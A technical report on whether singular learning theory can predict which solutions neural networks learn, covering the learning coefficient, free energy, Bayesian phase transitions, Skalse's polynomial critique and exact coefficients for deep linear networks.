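# Can singular learning theory predict which solutions neural networks learn, whatever their architecture?

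## What singular learning theory says about which solution is favoured

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics that deals with models in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. Sumio Watanabe developed it with his students and collaborators. He introduced its central number, the learning coefficient, in 2001 and set out the theory in a 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*. The theory covers neural networks, which Watanabe (2012) listed in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* alongside normal mixtures, hidden Markov models and Bayesian networks as models for which the usual large-sample approximations fail.

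People who train neural networks became interested in singular learning theory because a large network can fit its training data in an enormous number of ways, and these differ widely on inputs outside the data. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) cites the result that a two-layer network with only $2n+d$ parameters can fit any labelling of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions. We can therefore infer very little from a perfect fit about what the network will do on the next input. Anyone who could predict which solution training reaches would know something about the network's behaviour before building it.

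Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, began working on the theory in the early 2020s. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, said in a May 2024 podcast interview (AXRP, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*) that his group had spent three or four years on it, first for deep learning and more recently for alignment. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) presented a research programme that grew out of this work. The programme, developmental interpretability, studies a network's internal structure by following the stages in which it forms during training. Hoogland (2023), in *Developmental Interpretability*, promised tools that would detect the sudden onset of a dangerous capability, locate it inside the network and prevent it.

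The programme's aims have since grown. In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) compared today's AI developers to the builders of early steam engines, who improved their machines by tinkering, and whose boilers sometimes exploded, decades before thermodynamics explained how the engines worked. He described alignment as essentially a matter of choosing the right training data, and hoped that theory would let developers choose it rigorously enough to give a model the values they intend. He conceded that the programme models ordinary training as an idealised Bayesian process, and that there is a gap between the two.

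### Parameters, loss and posterior

A network has $d$ adjustable parameters, written together as $w$. The loss measures how badly the network predicts at a given $w$. In singular learning theory, the loss is the negative log-likelihood, which covers squared-error and cross-entropy losses. The population loss $L(w)$ is an average over the true distribution of data, while the training loss $L_n(w)$ is an average over the $n$ training examples. The theory uses "geometry" to mean the geometry of $L$.

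Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts at one setting and moves it downhill. A Bayesian learner works differently. It begins with a prior $\varphi(w)$, a probability density over all settings, and after $n$ examples it reweights every setting by how well that setting fits. The result is the posterior, whose density is proportional to

$$\varphi(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)}.$$

A Bayesian learner spreads probability over many parameter settings instead of choosing one. The solution it favours is the region of parameter space that holds most of the posterior probability.

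The models taught in a first statistics course are regular, which means that different parameters always give different predictions and that even an infinitesimal change in the parameters changes the predictions. Formally, the second condition is that the Fisher information matrix is positive definite. With enough data, the posterior of a regular model concentrates in a narrow, roughly Gaussian peak around a single best parameter setting, and more data only makes the peak narrower.

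Neural networks break both conditions. A ReLU unit, for example, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling the weights leading into it and halving the weights leading out doesn't change the network's behaviour. Murfet told AXRP that such symmetries are the boring ones, since every setting of the network has them. The interesting degeneracy differs between solutions. Levine gives an example in terms of weight matrices. If the weights leading out of a unit are all zero, the weights leading in can take any value without affecting the output. A solution that doesn't need that unit therefore has a space of equivalent settings around it that a solution needing the unit lacks.

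### Counting the settings that are nearly as good

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, turn this into a number by measuring volume. Pick a solution $w^*$, a local minimum of the population loss. Tolerate a small excess loss $\varepsilon$, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. Watanabe found the form this volume must take as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero:

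$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log\varepsilon)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, or the local learning coefficient (LLC) when only settings near one particular solution are counted. The whole number $m$ is the multiplicity. A low $\lambda$ means the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens, so near-optimal settings are plentiful and the solution is highly degenerate.

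For example, three small models each receive a random number $x$ with mean square 1 and should always output zero. The first computes $wx$, the second computes $w^2x$, and the third, a two-layer linear network with one unit per layer, computes $w_1w_2x$. Their mean squared errors are $w^2$, $w^4$ and $w_1^2w_2^2$. Every parameter ranges from −1 to 1.

With the loss $w^2$, the settings within tolerance run from $-\sqrt\varepsilon$ to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, a length of $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda=1/2$. With $w^4$ they run from $-\varepsilon^{1/4}$ to $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, and $\lambda=1/4$. The third loss is zero along both coordinate axes, and the settings within tolerance satisfy $|w_1w_2|\le\sqrt\varepsilon$. In each quadrant the area under that hyperbola is $\sqrt\varepsilon+\sqrt\varepsilon\log(1/\sqrt\varepsilon)$, so the total area is $4\varepsilon^{1/2}+2\varepsilon^{1/2}\log(1/\varepsilon)$.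 The logarithmic term dominates as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=2$.

The table adds an ordinary two-parameter bowl for comparison.

| Loss | Volume within tolerance $\varepsilon$ | $\lambda$ | $m$ | Share of the whole range at $\varepsilon=0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 | 1 | 1% |
| $w^4$ | $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 | 1 | 10% |
| $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | $\pi\varepsilon$ | 1 | 1 | 0.008% |
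| $w_1^2w_2^2$ | $4\varepsilon^{1/2}+2\varepsilon^{1/2}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% |

The last two rows have the same number of parameters, so counting parameters cannot distinguish them, but at this tolerance the crossed valleys contain about 700 times as many good settings as the bowl.

For a bowl in $d$ dimensions, $\lambda$ is $d/2$, and no model exceeds that value. On AXRP, Murfet gave the example of a loss with ten parameters that locally looks like a sum of only eight squares. Two directions are then free, so the coefficient is 4 instead of 5. Lau and colleagues also interpret $\lambda$ in terms of information. Once the tolerance is small, specifying the solution takes about $\lambda$ more bits each time the tolerance is halved. They prove that $\lambda$ is unchanged by any smooth change of parameters with a smooth inverse, unlike older measures of flatness based on the curvature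 of the loss. A change without a smooth inverse can alter $\lambda$. Replacing $w$ with $w^2$, which has no smooth inverse at zero, turns the first miniature model into the second and halves the coefficient.

When the loss is a product of powers, $\lambda$ can be calculated exactly. A parameter that has power $2k$ in the loss and power $h$ in the volume element gets the ratio $(h+1)/2k$. The smallest ratio is $\lambda$, and the number of parameters that tie for it is $m$. Other losses need a change of coordinates first. For the bowl, substituting $w_1=u$ and $w_2=uv$ turns the loss into $u^2(1+v^2)$ and gives the area element a factor of $|u|$, so the formula gives $(1+1)/2=1$, the correct value. The resolution of singularities, a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, guarantees that suitable coordinates always exist. Imai (2019), in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian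 information criterion*, calls finding them generally challenging, so for real networks researchers mostly estimate $\lambda$ by random sampling around a solution.

### From volume to free energy

The volume law matters for learning because the posterior is, roughly, a volume count at a tolerance that the amount of data sets. Before normalising, the posterior mass in a region around $w^*$ is

$$Z_n=\int e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

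The free energy is $F_n=-\log Z_n$, so the region with the lowest free energy holds the most posterior mass.

A rough derivation takes four steps. Replace the training loss by the population loss. Pull the factor $e^{-nL(w^*)}$ out of the integral, which leaves $e^{-n\times(\text{excess loss})}$ inside. That remaining factor is close to 1 wherever the excess loss is well below $1/n$ and close to 0 wherever it is well above, so the integral comes to about the prior density at $w^*$ times the volume $V(1/n)$. By the volume law this volume is $c\,n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$. Taking minus the logarithm of everything gives

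$$F_n\approx nL(w^*)+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+\text{constant}.$$

The first miniature model offers a check. The integral of $e^{-nw^2}$ over the whole line is $\sqrt{\pi/n}$, and minus its logarithm is $\tfrac12\log n$ plus a constant, with the $\lambda$ of 1/2 where it belongs. (The cut-off at ±1 makes no noticeable difference once $n$ is large.)

Most of Watanabe's achievement is in the first of those steps. The training loss is random, and near a degenerate solution its fluctuations can easily be larger than the slope of the population loss. He proved that the formula still holds under conditions discussed later in this section, with $nL_n(w^*)$ as its leading term and an error that stays bounded in probability. For regular models, the formula's penalty reduces to the $\tfrac d2\log n$ of the Bayesian information criterion. Levine adds that if the model can represent the truth exactly,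 a Bayesian learner's expected error on new data is $\lambda/n$ to leading order.

### When one solution overtakes another

The formula holds for each region of parameter space separately. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, use this to compare solutions within a single model. They divide the space into regions, each with its own best point, and calculate the free energy of each. Statisticians have long compared whole models this way, and internal model selection applies the same method to regions of one network's parameter space.

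Loss enters the free energy multiplied by $n$ and degeneracy enters multiplied by $\log n$. With little data, then, a degenerate solution can hold most of the posterior despite its worse loss, and with enough data the more accurate solution must overtake it. Chen and colleagues call the change of order a Bayesian phase transition. If solution A has the higher loss and solution B the higher coefficient, and the constants and multiplicities are set aside, the two free energies are equal when

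$$\frac{n}{\log n}=\frac{\lambda_B-\lambda_A}{L_A-L_B}.$$

Suppose A's loss is 0.01 higher than B's, A's coefficient is 5 and B's is 20. The right-hand side is then 1,500, which gives $n\approx 14{,}360$.

On either side of that number, the posterior strongly favours one solution. At 1,000 examples, A's penalty for its worse loss is 10 and B's penalty for its extra complexity is about 104, so the posterior odds in favour of A are around $e^{94}$. At 100,000 examples, A's penalty is 1,000 and B's is only about 173. The odds shift from 100 to 1 for A to 100 to 1 for B over roughly a thousand examples around the crossing, which is why people speak of the posterior jumping. Murfet regards these jumps as the main thing to know about singular models, because a regular model's posterior settles on its one best point without them.

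The figure of 14,360 is approximate. The multiplicity hardly affects it, since raising $m$ from 1 to 2 changes a free energy by about 2.3 at this sample size, against totals near 190. The constants matter more. If they favoured A by 10, the crossing would move to about 15,500. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these constants are poorly understood, and approximate them from the prior density at each solution. The crossing also depends on which examples are drawn. If the two solutions' losses on single examples differ by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference summed over 14,360 examples has a standard deviation of about 12, enough to shift the crossing by some 1,300 examples in either direction from one dataset to the next. A crossing still occurs when the loss gap is real and $n$ is large, but estimates of its location are rougher for crossings at small $n$.

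If B has both the lower loss and the lower coefficient, it is favoured at every $n$, ignoring constants. If the losses are exactly equal, the formula's preference depends only on the coefficients, and the odds in favour of the more degenerate solution grow like $n$ to the power of the difference between them. Ties matter for safety because, as Levine points out, two internal mechanisms can agree everywhere on the training distribution but differ outside it, and no test drawn from that distribution can tell them apart. A Bayesian learner favours the mechanism with the lower coefficient, which may as easily be a shortcut as the behaviour the designer intended.

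### The conditions

Watanabe's theorem assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The parameter space must be compact, which in practice means that the weights are bounded, and the prior must be positive at the solution. The log-likelihood ratio must be analytic in the parameters, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) groups the requirements into analyticity and mild regularity of the parameter space and prior.

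Analyticity is a problem for ReLU networks because a ReLU has a kink at zero. The population loss averages over inputs, which can smooth the kink away but doesn't always. Chen and colleagues found that the loss of their small ReLU network is analytic at many of the solutions they were interested in, but not at others.

A further condition is relative finite variance. All the best settings in a region must give the same predictions, and when a setting is slightly worse than the best, the amount by which it is worse may vary across examples only in proportion to its average. Lau and colleagues note that this condition holds automatically when the model can reproduce the true distribution exactly, as with synthetic data from a target network. They say it is unclear whether the assumption is reasonable for real data. They add that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and can often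 be relaxed case by case.

The theorem's condition that least matches current practice is the limit, in which $n$ goes to infinity while the network stays the same size, whereas developers enlarge networks and datasets together. The formula doesn't give the sample size at which the error term becomes negligible. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) calls Watanabe's theory "inherently asymptotic" and develops a version for finite samples. Yet a phase transition is by definition an event at finite $n$. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this tension, and suspect that it is hard to settle by theory alone whether the formula is good enough in a given range for a given system. Murfet said on AXRP that the unknown lower-order terms could in principle keep the transitions from ever occurring in real systems, even toy ones.

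### What "architecture-agnostic" can mean

Enthusiasts often describe the theory as indifferent to architecture, and the description runs together a claim that is true and one that is false.

Subject to the conditions above, the free energy of a region has the same form, $nL+\lambda\log n$, whether the model is a transformer, an image classifier or a polynomial. The measuring tools are general for the same reason. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a post about transformers, claims that one can discover stages of development in a "model- and data-agnostic way" by probing the local geometry of the loss.

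The favoured solution can differ between architectures. To use the formula, somebody has to find the candidate solutions, their losses and their coefficients afresh for each architecture. For example, the three miniature models learn the same function from the same data, but the function's coefficient is 1/2 in one model, 1/4 in another, and 1/2 with a multiplicity of 2 in the third. Similarly, any solid melts when its free energy equals that of the liquid, but this fact alone isn't enough to work out the melting point of iron.

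A preference for low $\lambda$ does not guarantee a preference for simple functions. Lau and colleagues point out that $\lambda$ measures how complex a solution is for one particular model to implement, and that a different model may rank the same functions in a different order. The order depends on the parameter-function map, the rule by which an architecture turns parameters into an input-output function. Lau and colleagues think it is possible that the rankings largely agree across realistic neural networks, but they leave this to future work.

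### Three things one might predict

"Predicting the solution" covers several tasks of quite unequal difficulty.

The free energy formula compares solutions that a network could plausibly settle into, but it needs a list of those solutions as an input. Finding them requires analysing the loss function, which can be done by hand for a small model. Nobody can currently do this for a large model, so the practical substitute is to train the network and see which solution it reaches.

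Singular learning theory can also predict which candidate solution the posterior favours at a given amount of data, and this is where the theory is strongest. Each solution's loss and learning coefficient determine the ranking, up to constants. The ranking is a prediction in advance when these numbers are derived algebraically. Estimates from sampling around a solution that training has already found can be useful, but they describe a finished run. Lau and colleagues point out that exact coefficients are unavailable for most models, with deep linear networks the most realistic exception.

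The formula gives a critical number of examples for moving from one solution to another, but training proceeds in steps, often with repeated passes over the same dataset, so the formula doesn't directly predict when a network in training will make the move. Chen and colleagues state that transitions in the posterior and transitions in training need not be related. The posterior only has to reweight regions, but gradient descent has to travel between them, so a jump in the posterior may have no counterpart in training if, for instance, the regions lie far apart or a high barrier of loss separates them. Chen and colleagues do conjecture that every sudden transition in training has an underlying Bayesian transition between the same two solutions. Murfet, a co-author of that conjecture, told AXRP that there is so far no rigorous justification for treating longer training like more samples, and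 that researchers assume the two are similar, make a prediction and then check it.

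## A polynomial learner that separates a low learning coefficient from simplicity

In November 2023, Joar Skalse challenged the hope that a low learning coefficient goes with a simple function. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023), he argued that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise, or do well on inputs outside their training data.

He begins by contrasting a polynomial with a neural network. We should expect a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points to predict poorly on new inputs, but a network with 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits predicts new digits well. (A commenter objected that polynomial fits also often improve as one adds terms beyond the number of data points.) The network could have fitted its images in many ways that predict new digits poorly, so something must steer it towards the good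 ones. This tendency to learn some functions rather than others that fit equally well is called inductive bias.

For a Bayesian learner, Skalse argues, the inductive bias depends on the prior and on the parameter-function map. Singular learning theory abstracts from both, so in his view it cannot explain generalisation. He illustrates this with a learner of degree-4 polynomials that has 15 parameters:

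$$f(x)=\theta_1x^4+\theta_2\theta_3x^3+\theta_4\theta_5\theta_6x^2+\theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}x+\theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}.$$

The post originally used one parameter for the constant term and a product of five for $x^4$. A commenter pointed out that this seemed to make the constant function the most degenerate solution, the opposite of what the argument needed. Skalse agreed that he had put the parameters "the wrong way around" and reversed them.

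If the learner has only one data point, $f(1)=1$, the functions $1$, $x$, $x^2$, $x^3$ and $x^4$ all fit it. Skalse considers $1$ the best guess because it is the simplest. He claims that $x^4$ has the lowest learning coefficient, since more directions in parameter space leave the function unchanged around $x^4$ than around $1$. If he is right, the learner would prefer the complicated function while satisfying every assumption of the theory.

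### Working out the coefficients

Skalse ranked the functions' learning coefficients by counting free directions. Murfet, replying to the original version, said he wasn't sure which function had the lower coefficient. The coefficients can be calculated by hand, and they differ from what Skalse claimed.

When the inputs take at least five different values, the data determine the whole polynomial, and the mean squared error lies between two constant multiples of the sum of the squared errors in the five polynomial coefficients. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, proves that two quantities related by such bounds have the same $\lambda$ and $m$, so we can work with the simpler sum.

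Each polynomial coefficient has its own parameters, so the posterior integral is a product of five integrals. Each of these behaves like $n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$, and multiplying them adds the five values of $\lambda$ and the five values of $m-1$. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (Drton, Gross and colleagues, 2025) lists this rule among the standard ones for such calculations.

That leaves one coefficient at a time, written as a product of $k$ parameters:

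- If its target value is zero, the loss is the square of the product. Every parameter has power 2 and gets the ratio 1/2, and all $k$ of them tie, so $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=k$.
- If its target value isn't zero, none of the parameters can be zero at a solution. The product then has a nonzero slope and can itself serve as a coordinate, in which the loss is a plain square. So $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=1$.

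Either way, the contribution to $\lambda$ is 1/2, and the total is 5/2 for every polynomial the learner can represent. Only the multiplicity varies, and the table gives its value at each function's most degenerate parameters.

| Target function | $\lambda$ | $m$, original map | $m$, corrected map |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0$ | 5/2 | 11 | 11 |
| $1$ | 5/2 | 11 | 7 |
| $x$ | 5/2 | 10 | 8 |
| $x^2$ | 5/2 | 9 | 9 |
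| $x^3$ | 5/2 | 8 | 10 |
| $x^4$ | 5/2 | 7 | 11 |

Counting free directions is misleading because the directions aren't all free at once. When a product of five parameters has to be zero, any four can vary freely, but only while the fifth stays at zero. That is one condition, and it reduces the volume as much as setting a single parameter to zero. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) counts conditions in a similar way in a general theorem. It defines complexity as codimension, roughly the number of independent conditions on the parameters, and bounds the local learning coefficient by sums with one term per condition. Every polynomial here imposes five conditions.

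A higher multiplicity lowers the free energy slightly, through the $\log\log n$ term. The original map therefore gives the zero function a small advantage over $x^4$, and the corrected map gives $x^4$ a small advantage over $1$. But these functions aren't competing solutions for the same data, because once the data determine the polynomial, every other polynomial has a higher loss and is ruled out as $n$ grows.

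Skalse's single data point does leave the functions in competition. Since the free energy formula needs many examples, suppose that someone measures the output at $x=1$ over and over, with noise. The excess loss is then proportional to the square of

$$\theta_1+\theta_2\theta_3+\theta_4\theta_5\theta_6+\theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}+\theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}-1.$$

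Because $\theta_1$ appears on its own, this expression has slope 1 in the $\theta_1$ direction everywhere. The expression can therefore replace $\theta_1$ as a coordinate, which turns the loss into a plain square. Every parameter setting that fits has $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=1$, whichever polynomial it produces. The original map gives the same result. So the learning coefficient doesn't rank $x^4$ above $1$, or any fitting function above any other.

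The learner is still biased, but the bias comes from the prior volume around each function, which the free energy formula puts into its constant, and not from $\lambda$. If each parameter is drawn uniformly between −2 and 2, a product of five parameters lands within 0.1 of zero about 32% of the time, while a single parameter does so 5% of the time. The corrected map therefore makes a constant term near zero more likely than an $x^4$ term near zero. Among the polynomials through the data point, those close to $x^4$ (all other coefficients within 0.1 of zero) have about 17 times the prior weight of those similarly close to $1$. With the original map, the odds are 17 to 1 in favour of $1$. Skalse was therefore right that the corrected learner leans towards the complicated function.

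### Simplicity relative to a model

Murfet didn't dispute that the learning coefficient can disagree with ordinary ideas of simplicity. Replying under Skalse's post, he guessed that Skalse had in mind something like Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a function on a universal computer. This is meant to be a property of the function alone. The local learning coefficient instead measures how much information it takes to refine an almost correct parameter setting within one particular model. Murfet accepted that someone could build a learner in which refining a solution near $x^2$ takes little information and refining one near the zero function takes a lot.

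*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) describes the same quantity in terms of codes. Suppose a sender transmits $n$ data points to a receiver who has the same statistical model. They can use a code that is about $\lambda\log n$ longer than the best code they could use if they knew the true distribution. If they share a different model, $\lambda$ can change even though the data are the same.

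Skalse answered that his example was meant to show exactly this, and that he and Murfet didn't seem to disagree about any technical claim. He called it a type error to say that a function has a low learning coefficient, because the coefficient also depends on the architecture.

Murfet then separated two puzzles. The first is how a model with far more parameters than it seems to need can generalise at all. He thinks singular learning theory comes close to resolving this, apart from open questions such as whether the large-$n$ limit is appropriate and how the posterior relates to SGD. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on the data people care about. He considers the existing results far from sufficient to explain this, and says any answer needs an ingredient specific to neural networks. Skalse replied that this was his criticism, adding, "I could not have described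 it better myself". Murfet also conceded that some popular expositions had let readers believe the theory had solved the second puzzle.

They still disagreed about what to study next. Murfet cited a formula by Watanabe in which the expected error of parameters drawn from the posterior is roughly the loss plus $(\lambda+\nu)/n$, where $\nu$ is the singular fluctuation. To explain why networks generalise, one could then ask why the loss, $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are low for networks on natural data. Skalse agreed that this reduced the problem, but thought that studying the parameter-function map directly would get closer to a solution.

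Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected separately to Skalse's claim that the theory abstracts from the prior and the map. He pointed out in a comment that the learning coefficient depends on the true distribution, the prior and the map together. He is right about the map, which the calculation above requires, but Skalse is closer to the truth about the prior. Drton and colleagues note that if the prior is smooth and positive everywhere, its precise form does not affect $\lambda$ or $m$. It does affect the constant term, which contains the polynomial learner's 17 to 1 preference. Murfet himself noted that the volume of a region enters the free energy only through this term. The term matters little in the limit of large $n$, but Skalse wanted an explanation for small datasets.

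In a reply to the author of a popular exposition, Skalse called his polynomial "definitely pathological" and said that in actual neural networks a low learning coefficient almost certainly correlates with simplicity. One commenter sketched a reason. Suppose a network with three hidden units generates the data and a network with four units learns them. The learner can switch off its spare unit in several ways, for instance by setting the unit's outgoing weights to zero and leaving its incoming weights free. Data from a four-unit network would leave no such freedom, so the simpler target has the lower coefficient. Skalse asked whether this simply assumes that the inductive bias of neural networks matches people's prior beliefs about the world. The commenter answered that it instead assumes that smaller networks better match the process that generates the world's data. The sketch is still the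 kind of argument Skalse was asking for, because it starts from how the architecture uses its weights.

Skalse's own explanation is that a neural network's map from parameters to functions gives exponentially more parameter settings to functions of low Kolmogorov complexity, and that gradient descent behaves much like sampling from the settings that fit the training data. Another commenter pointed out that the general argument for such a bias only limits how much volume complicated functions can have. It applies to any map with a short description, including maps that generalise badly, so it doesn't explain why networks generalise better than polynomials. Skalse's explanation therefore also needs an analysis of the particular map.

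### A loss with a kink

Skalse's other example concerns the claim that the most singular points, where several valleys of low loss cross, eventually dominate the posterior. He takes two parameters $u$ and $v$ with the loss $\min(|u|,|v|)$. The loss is zero along both axes, and the origin is the most singular point. He says a random walk over low-loss settings will visit the neighbourhood of the origin more often than that of any other single point, but will spend most of its time elsewhere.

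The areas support his claim. Within the square from −1 to 1, the settings with loss below $\varepsilon$ form two crossing strips of width $2\varepsilon$. The part where both parameters are within 0.1 of zero makes up about 10% of the total area, however small $\varepsilon$ is. For the analytic loss $u^2v^2$, which has the same two valleys, the share of that central part is 18% at $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$, 55% at $10^{-8}$ and 76% at $10^{-16}$. This share tends to 100% as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, in line with the theory. But with $n$ examples the posterior concentrates on settings with loss below about $1/n$, so it takes something like a hundred million examples for the central part to hold half of the posterior.

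A network with ReLU activations has kinks in its loss, so the theorem may not cover it. Skalse doesn't consider this a serious problem on its own, because smooth analytic functions can approximate a ReLU as closely as one likes. He worries about combining that approximation with infinite data. A smoothed loss differs from the kinked one only below some small scale, but as $n$ grows, the posterior's tolerance eventually falls below that scale. After that, the theorem describes the smoothed loss instead of the network's own. A critic in the discussion under *My impression of singular learning theory* similarly argued that two functions can be close everywhere and still behave quite differently at a singularity.

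Skalse chose his loss by hand rather than deriving it from a network. His example proves that singular points may not dominate when the loss isn't analytic. It doesn't prove that they fail to dominate at the solutions real ReLU networks reach, where averaging over inputs may have smoothed the kinks away.

### A learner for which the objection holds

Neither version of the 15-parameter learner has the property Skalse wanted, but it isn't hard to construct one that does. Take two parameters between −2 and 2 and let

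$$f(x)=(1+a^3)\,x^4+b^3.$$

The data are again repeated measurements at $x=1$, where the true output is 1. The excess loss is proportional to $(a^3+b^3)^2$, so every setting with $b=-a$ fits perfectly. Setting $a=b=0$ gives the function $x^4$, and setting $a=-1$, $b=1$ gives the constant function $1$.

The polynomial $a^3+b^3$ has a nonzero slope around the constant function, so the loss is a plain square in suitable coordinates and $\lambda=1/2$. The slope vanishes around $x^4$. Substituting $a=u$ and $b=uv$ turns the loss into $u^6(1+v^3)^2$ and gives the area element a factor of $|u|$. The ratio for $u$ is $(1+1)/6=1/3$, which is smaller than the other factor's ratio of 1/2, so $\lambda=1/3$. Both functions fit the data perfectly and the learner is analytic, yet its posterior moves towards $x^4$. The odds against the constant function grow only like $n^{1/6}$, so they rise tenfold for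 every millionfold increase in data.

Swapping the roles of the two terms gives $f(x)=(1+a^3)+b^3x^4$. This learner has the same number of parameters and the same loss on these data, and if the parameters are unbounded it can represent the same functions. Its posterior moves towards the constant function $1$. The free energy formula is correct for both learners, but we can't use it to predict which function the posterior will favour without first working out how each learner's function depends on $a$ and $b$.

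## Deep linear networks, where the coefficient is known exactly

The polynomial learners were small enough to analyse by hand. Deep linear networks are the largest networks with known learning coefficients, and the formula works for any number of parameters. A deep linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another:

$$f(x)=W_N\cdots W_2W_1x.$$

An ordinary network applies a nonlinear function, such as a ReLU, between the multiplications. Without it, the matrices multiply into a single matrix, so extra layers don't let the network compute anything new. They do change the loss, because many different sets of factors have the same product. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, prove that the squared-error loss of a network with $N$ layers is a polynomial of degree $2N$ in the weights.

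### The coefficient of a product of matrices

The formula depends on the layer widths and on the rank of the target matrix that generates the data. The rank is the number of the matrix's nonzero singular values, which measure how strongly it acts along each of its independent directions. *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) states the main assumption, that the target is linear and has a rank the network can reach.

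Statisticians know the two-layer case as reduced-rank regression. According to *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024), Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe found its coefficient for every combination of widths and rank in 2005. Let $H_0$, $H_1$ and $H_2$ be the numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs, let $r$ be the target's rank, and let $\Delta_j=H_j-r$ be the width each layer has to spare. Then

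$$\lambda=\frac{r(H_0+H_2-r)}{2}+R.$$

The first term is half the number of independent entries in a matrix of rank $r$. The remainder $R$ is the cost of keeping the rest of the product at zero:

- If one $\Delta_j$ is larger than the other two together, $R$ is half the product of the two smaller ones, and $m=1$.
- Otherwise $R=\frac18\left[2(\Delta_0\Delta_1+\Delta_1\Delta_2+\Delta_0\Delta_2)-\Delta_0^2-\Delta_1^2-\Delta_2^2\right]$ with $m=1$ if the three add up to an even number. If the sum is odd, $R$ is larger by 1/8 and $m=2$.

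For example, take a network with 6 inputs, 2 hidden units and 3 outputs.

| Rank of target | Spare widths | First term | $R$ | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6, 2, 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 5, 1, 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 4, 0, 1 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The network has 18 weights, so a regular model of the same size would have $\lambda=9$. The zero target has the lowest coefficient because setting the six output weights to zero produces it, whatever the other twelve are. Each of these six conditions contributes 1/2 to the coefficient.

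Aoyagi extended the result to any number of layers in 2024. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, restates the formula and shows that adding a bias (a constant offset) to every unit raises $\lambda$ by half the number of outputs. The first term keeps its form, with the widths of the input and output layers. The remainder depends only on a set of the narrowest layers. If that set has $\ell+1$ members, then

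$$R=\frac{1}{4\ell}\Big(\sum\Delta_j\Big)^2-\frac14\sum\Delta_j^2+\frac{a(\ell-a)}{4\ell},\qquad m=a(\ell-a)+1,$$

where the sums run over the set and $a$ is the remainder when $\sum\Delta_j$ is divided by $\ell$. A layer belongs to the set if $\ell\Delta_j$ is no larger than $\sum\Delta_j$, and every layer outside it must have a larger $\ell\Delta_j$.

Depth tends to lower the coefficient. If every layer has width 3 and the target is zero, $\lambda$ is 4.5 with one layer, 3.5 with two, and 3 with three or more, even though each layer adds nine weights. Lau and colleagues applied the formula to random networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers and found the same downward trend.

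These numbers can be predicted in advance because they depend only on the widths and the target's rank. Nonlinear networks are much harder. Aoyagi treats three-layer ReLU networks, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives bounds instead of exact values. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm for any polynomial loss with rational coefficients, but only in two parameters.

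### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by measuring how much the loss rises when they randomly perturb the weights around a solution $w^*$. Their method has four steps.

1. Record the training loss $L_n(w^*)$ at the solution.
2. Start a random walk there. At every step, compute the gradient of the loss on a small batch of examples and change the weights by
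$$\Delta w=\frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big[-n\beta\,\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(w)+\gamma(w^*-w)\Big]+\text{Gaussian noise of variance }\epsilon,$$
with $\beta=1/\log n$. This is SGLD, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, with an added pull of strength $\gamma$ towards the solution.
3. Discard the early part of the walk, before the loss has levelled off.
4. Average the loss over the rest of the walk, subtract $L_n(w^*)$, and multiply by $n\beta$.

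In symbols, the estimate is

$$\hat\lambda(w^*)=n\beta\,\Big[\,\text{average of }L_n(w)-L_n(w^*)\Big].$$

The miniature models from the start of the report show why this works. If the random walk samples $w$ in proportion to $e^{-n\beta w^2}$, the average of $w^2$ is $1/(2n\beta)$, and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives 1/2. For the loss $w^4$, the average of $w^4$ is $1/(4n\beta)$, which gives 1/4, and both answers are correct. Watanabe proved that with $\beta$ proportional to $1/\log n$ the estimate is unbiased in the limit of large $n$, provided the sampling is exact and stays inside a bounded neighbourhood.

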